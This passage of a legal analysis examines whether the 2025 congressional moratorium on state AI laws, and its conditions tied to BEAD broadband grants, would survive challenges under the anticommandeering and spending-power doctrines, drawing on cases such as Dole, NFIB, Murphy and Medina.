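Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on May 16, 2025, to oppose the moratorium. They objected that the bill would remove state protections without replacing them. The office of the Tennessee Attorney General, which led the group with Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, said the bill lacked "a viable federal regulatory framework." This objection resembles Rubenstein's point about the lack of a federal scheme, but the attorneys general raised it as a matter of policy, and their letter contained no Tenth Amendment argument.

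Rubenstein writes that state attorneys general warned that the ban was likely unconstitutional, citing a June 18 press conference. The Senate Commerce Committee announced that event in *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, which leads with harm to consumers and presents Nick Brown of Washington, a Democrat, and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican, as warning about AI-enabled fraud and theft. The announcement is weak evidence that attorneys general as a group had adopted the constitutional argument.

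Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that state attorneys general used similar arguments when Congress considered another ban that autumn, this time with President Trump's support. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote on November 21 that preemption would "undermine the federalist system" (California Attorney General, 2025). He asked that any federal AI law set a minimum that states could exceed, but he did not claim that Congress lacked the power to preempt state laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, objected to a broad moratorium "in the absence of a substantive federal framework" (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*).

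On November 25, 36 attorneys general, including some from territories and the District of Columbia, sent lawmakers a joint letter. Reports had suggested that Congress might put the ban into a military funding bill, according to the Morristown Minute. The summary by NAAG (2025), the attorneys general's national association, emphasizes scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children and older people. It also describes a request for federal and state governments to develop rules together, but mentions no constitutional objection. The signers did not thereby concede that a ban would be valid, since a letter to lawmakers is not a legal brief and they could have raised the Tenth Amendment later in court.

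### How federal duties would change the analysis

Many of these objections would be weaker if Congress regulated AI itself. Suppose a federal law required every chatbot to disclose that it is AI and barred states from imposing different disclosure rules. The Utah company would then have a duty to follow the federal rule and a right to follow only that one. Both Rubenstein and Riggs would call this preemption.

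Adding federal duties to the same bill might not be enough, however. The sports betting law had a separate section that restricted private parties, and the Court still struck down its order to the states. Riggs makes a related point about *Printz*, where the Court struck down the command to police officers despite extensive federal regulation of gun sales. The duties help most when they cover the same subject as the state laws that Congress wants to displace. If Congress only required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, Rubenstein could still argue that a ban on Utah's chatbot law regulated no private party. The mismatch would not matter to Riggs, since he thinks the ban is valid even without the safety plans.

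Congress could also fix the wording without adding any duties. Riggs suggests a law that makes everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. A version that also covered existing laws and civil fines would have done most of what the House text did and stated companies' right explicitly. Rubenstein maintains that the commandeering rule requires more than a change in wording, and he might still object to an immunity not tied to any particular activity. But a court would find it much harder to call such an immunity a command to the states. The clearer wording might have been harder to pass, because members of Congress would have had to vote openly to make AI companies immune from state law.

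## Whether Congress could attach the ban to broadband money

Congress could almost certainly have offered states new money in return for not enforcing their AI laws. Cruz's version went further, because a state that accepted a small new grant would also have risked losing a much larger one it already held. Courts would have been more skeptical of that threat. They might also have had to decide whether the ban was only a condition of the grant or an order that AI companies could enforce in court, which would have brought back the commandeering question.

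### Four drafts in one month

The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the program. According to Inside Global Tech, the Byrd Rule prompted the switch from a ban to a grant condition. A limit on who may receive federal money at least concerns federal spending. The switch also strengthened Cruz's constitutional case, since Congress can often pay states to do things it cannot order them to do.

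| Draft | Length of ban | States barred from enforcing AI laws | Parliamentarian's reported advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 5 | 10 years | All | None before Cruz revised it |
| June 25 | 10 years | Those receiving BEAD money after enactment | Allowed on June 21, then reopened |
| June 27 | 10 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | Allowed if the conditions reached only the new money |
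| June 29 | 5 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | None |

The $500 million was already in the June 5 draft, though some accounts describe it as a late-June addition. The advocacy group TCAI reprinted that draft in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The draft required NTIA to give no more BEAD money to states that enforced AI laws, and let it take back earlier awards. But its central sentence barred every "eligible entity", which includes every state, from enforcing such laws, whether or not it took any money. The draft therefore reads most naturally as a nationwide ban with a funding penalty attached, which is how the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described it in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*.

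Before the parliamentarian approved the text on June 21, Cruz revised it to call the ban a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million of the new money for NTIA to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. According to Axios (2025), the provision passed the parliamentarian's review because the Congressional Budget Office had assigned parts of it a small budgetary effect.

The parliamentarian reopened her review within days. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that the text did not make clear whether the condition applied to the new $500 million or to the whole program. On June 27 she advised that the provision complied as long as its conditions applied only to the new money, according to a Senate Democratic statement quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled.

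Two days later Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with added protection for state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But Cruz withdrew the amendment on July 1, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), and then voted for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate therefore struck the original ten-year version.

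### How a small grant could endanger a large one

The five-year text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, operated through three subsections of the BEAD statute. Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD award and a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of chatbots, illustrates how the subsections work together.

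Under subsection (p), NTIA could not give Utah any of the new $500 million unless the state complied with subsection (q). Under (q), if Utah took any of that money, it could not enforce its AI laws for five years. If it enforced one anyway, subsection (g) let NTIA "deobligate grant funds awarded" to the state, meaning withdraw money that the government had already committed. Subsection (g) was not limited to the new funds, so Utah could also have lost the $317 million.

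In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI identified this problem in the June 25 text. They thought it clear from the wording that (g) covered all $42.45 billion, and noted that even an unintentional violation could trigger it. They also warned that if NTIA withdrew a state's money for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the ban to get it back. The five-year text removed the second risk by limiting (p) to the new funds, but left the first in place.

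The new $500 million was about 1.2 percent of the original $42.45 billion. After the $25 million set-aside, $475 million remained for the states. If NTIA had divided it in the same proportions as the original awards, Utah's 0.75 percent share would have been about $3.5 million. By accepting it, Utah would have put roughly 90 times that amount at risk.

Cruz replied that states could decline the money. In a one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the Senate Commerce Committee called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states" and promised that states declining the new money would face no conditions. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast for *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) that the provision applied only to the $500 million. By June 30, however, the office was saying that a state could lose existing BEAD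 money, but only if it took the new funds, as Neenan (2025) reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. This later position concedes Bullock and Arnold's main point about states that accept the new funds.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that states could safely decline the new money. Her objection to the June 25 text was strong because the text restricted money for "any other subgrantee," and states had not yet passed their BEAD awards on to the internet providers that would build the networks. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* argued that Utah's $317 million would therefore be frozen until the state certified compliance with the ban, even if it wanted none of the new money.

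The June 27 revision fixed most of this, so she made a different argument about the five-year text. States still needed federal approval of their spending plans, and she warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could withhold it until a state took the new money. The text did not authorize that, but it also didn't create a separate application process for the $500 million. Lutnick had added to the suspicion by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI." An optional program would create one only if nearly every state joined.

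### Applying *South Dakota v. Dole*

The main precedent on grant conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. The Supreme Court upheld the condition without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly. Under *Dole*, a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the federal program, not violate another part of the Constitution, and not be coercive.

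Courts defer heavily to Congress on what serves the general welfare, and promoting AI investment would easily qualify. Funding conditions also may not violate other parts of the Constitution, but that rule mainly stops Congress from paying states to act unconstitutionally, such as by discriminating by race. A state may constitutionally decline to enforce its own AI laws, so the rule would not have been an obstacle.

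The rule that grant conditions must be clear comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities claimed a right to better treatment under a federal grant statute. The Court compared such statutes to contracts and held that a state must be able to tell what it is agreeing to. Because Congress had not clearly made the treatment a condition of the grant, Pennsylvania did not have to provide it.

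Cruz's text clearly contained a condition, but the five-year version made the condition's scope hard to judge. That version protected generally applicable laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." In a second commentary under the same title, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this wording would probably not protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, because nearly all of the act's burden falls on AI companies. Blackburn particularly wanted to save the act, which prohibits imitating performers' voices. Cantwell raised the same doubt about state robocall laws, one of which dates from 1981. Courts don't require Congress to settle every application of a condition in advance, so the text would probably have survived. But a state that had misjudged in good faith whether one of these laws was protected would have had a strong argument against losing its whole award.

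Whether the condition related to the program depends on which money is at stake. The drafts allowed BEAD funds to pay for AI infrastructure, and the committee argued that a state taking money to deploy AI should not hinder its deployment. That connection is reasonable for the new $500 million but much weaker for an earlier grant to lay fiber in rural Utah, because a rule on chatbot disclosures does not slow that work. In *Dole*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age too loosely connected to building highways, but the majority was satisfied that it affected highway safety. The Court has never struck down a grant condition for being unrelated, so even the weaker connection might have been enough.

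### How much pressure is coercion

The Court has struck down only one grant condition as coercive. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all of its Medicaid money, including what it received for people already covered. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that this left states no real choice. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Medicaid took up more than 20 percent of the average state's budget and that the federal government paid at least half, so a state stood to lose over 10 percent of its budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

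As a share of the state budget, West Virginia's BEAD award falls between the amounts at stake in *Dole* and *NFIB*. The state received about $1.21 billion, and McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, puts its annual budget at $20.4 billion, so the award equals 5.9 percent of one year's budget. But BEAD is a one-time award, while Medicaid money arrives every year. Spread over the five years of the ban, West Virginia's possible loss is about 1.2 percent of its budget a year, more than twice the share in *Dole* but about an eighth of the share in *NFIB*.

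Those figures are based on the state losing everything. If it declined the new money, it would give up about $14 million by the same formula, or less than 0.1 percent of one year's budget. That isn't coercion by any standard the Court has used.

### New conditions on old grants

*NFIB* also concerned changes to the terms of funding that states already relied on. Roberts, quoting *Pennhurst*, wrote that Congress may not surprise states with "retroactive" conditions after they have accepted a grant. Congress had reserved the right to amend the Medicaid statute, but Roberts considered the expansion too different from the old program for states to have anticipated.

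Lack of notice was a serious problem for the June 5 draft. States had joined BEAD to build broadband networks, under a statute that did not mention AI. By June 2025, NTIA had committed all $42.45 billion to them, though most could not spend it until their final plans were approved. The draft would have let NTIA withdraw those awards from any state that enforced an AI law, without asking the state to agree to anything. A BEAD award is smaller than a Medicaid budget, but a state could hardly have foreseen this condition when it applied.

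The five-year text is easier to defend because a state could keep its old money by refusing the new money, and a state that accepted could read in the statute what it was risking. Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that refused the new program lost its old money. The five-year text therefore looks more like a harsh penalty clause than a retroactive condition. If Lutnick had made acceptance a requirement for approving a state's broadband plan, as Cantwell feared, states could no longer have safely refused the new money, and *NFIB* would have applied much more directly.

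Even a successful challenge might not have defeated the whole provision. In *NFIB* the Court barred the government from taking existing Medicaid funds but let willing states join the expansion. A court could similarly have protected the old BEAD awards and left the ban in force as a condition of the new $500 million.

State attorneys general do not seem to have developed these arguments against Cruz's version. Cantwell listed 40 of them among the bill's opponents in the Senate Commerce Committee's June 25 release, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*. The same number signed the May 16 letter, three weeks before Cruz tied the ban to broadband grants.

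### Whether companies could enforce the ban

A state that breaks a grant condition normally risks losing the grant, but its law stays in force. Bullock and Arnold thought that (q) would "probably" also block enforcement of the state's law. It provided that no covered state "may enforce" its AI laws, did not mention the Department of Commerce, and did not make the loss of funds the only remedy. They compared it to the Airline Deregulation Act, under which airlines won an injunction in *Morales* against state rules on fare advertising. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025), a further commentary, described two ways a company could invoke the ban in court. If it expected a state to sue, it could ask a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable, or wait and raise the ban as a defense.

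They wrote that commentary on June 26, 2025, the day the Supreme Court made private lawsuits under grant statutes harder to bring. South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid program because it provides abortions. Federal law requires states to let Medicaid patients use any qualified provider, so Planned Parenthood and a patient sued under Section 1983, the statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, the Court held that the Medicaid provision did not create such a right. Congress must create one unambiguously, and grant statutes rarely do, because the usual remedy when a state violates them is for the federal government to cut off the money.

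An AI company suing under Section 1983 would almost certainly have lost after *Medina*, since subsection (q) mentions states and AI systems but neither companies nor rights. The airlines in *Morales* relied instead on the federal courts' traditional power to stop state officials from violating federal law. That route is also uncertain for a grant condition. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Court refused to let health care providers sue this way over Idaho's Medicaid payment rates, partly because Congress had provided for withholding funds and partly because the legal standard was too vague for judges to apply. Subsection (g) also provided for withdrawing funds, and "undue or disproportionate burden" is a vague standard too.

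A company could have raised the ban more easily as a defense, because it does not need a right to sue when a state is already suing it. Grant statutes can also displace state law, as in *Wos v. E.M.A.* (2013), where the Court held that federal Medicaid law preempted a North Carolina statute claiming up to a third of some patients' injury settlements. Bullock and Arnold's "probably" is therefore reasonable for a company defending itself against a fine, but after *Medina* it is too confident for a company that wants to sue first.

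If the defense worked, (q) would be more than a condition, because Utah could not collect its fine even if it were willing to give up the grant. For the June 5 draft, which bound states that took no money, this raises the same *Murphy* question as the House text. The five-year text is easier to defend because Utah agreed to the ban by taking the money, but the text did not make clear whether a state could escape the ban by returning the grant. A ban that outlasted the grant would be hard to call a condition of it, and its defenders would have to rely instead on the commerce power and on Riggs's theory that such a ban gives companies an implied federal right. *Medina* makes that theory awkward, because the company would be claiming a right to be free of state law based on wording that probably gives it no right to sue. The theory could still succeed, because the legal tests differ.

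Arnold and Bullock also thought that private enforcement violated the Byrd Rule, because lawsuits by outsiders are not a term of a grant between the federal government and a state. They proposed that the only remedy be denying or withdrawing the new BEAD money. That change would also have removed most of the constitutional doubts, including those about the threat to the old awards.

### Conditions without a new statute

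On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried to impose a similar condition without Congress. His executive order told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of an estimated $21 billion in BEAD money left over after NTIA had ordered states to adopt cheaper plans. Cruz's version would have written the AI condition into the statute, whereas the existing BEAD law never mentions AI. McGrail, who works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues persuasively that the law does not let NTIA add such a condition. But the law also sharply limits how states can challenge NTIA's decisions in court. The order has had little visible result. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, had promised guidance on the leftover money for the summer of 2026. States were still waiting for it on September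 30, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

A dispute over a different BEAD condition may reach the courts sooner. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion from the program but kept its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic. The program's terms forbid such laws, as Johnson (2026) explains in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, and NTIA did not change its position when the state objected. If NTIA tries to take the money back, a court may have to decide how far the conditions on a broadband grant can restrict a state's other laws.
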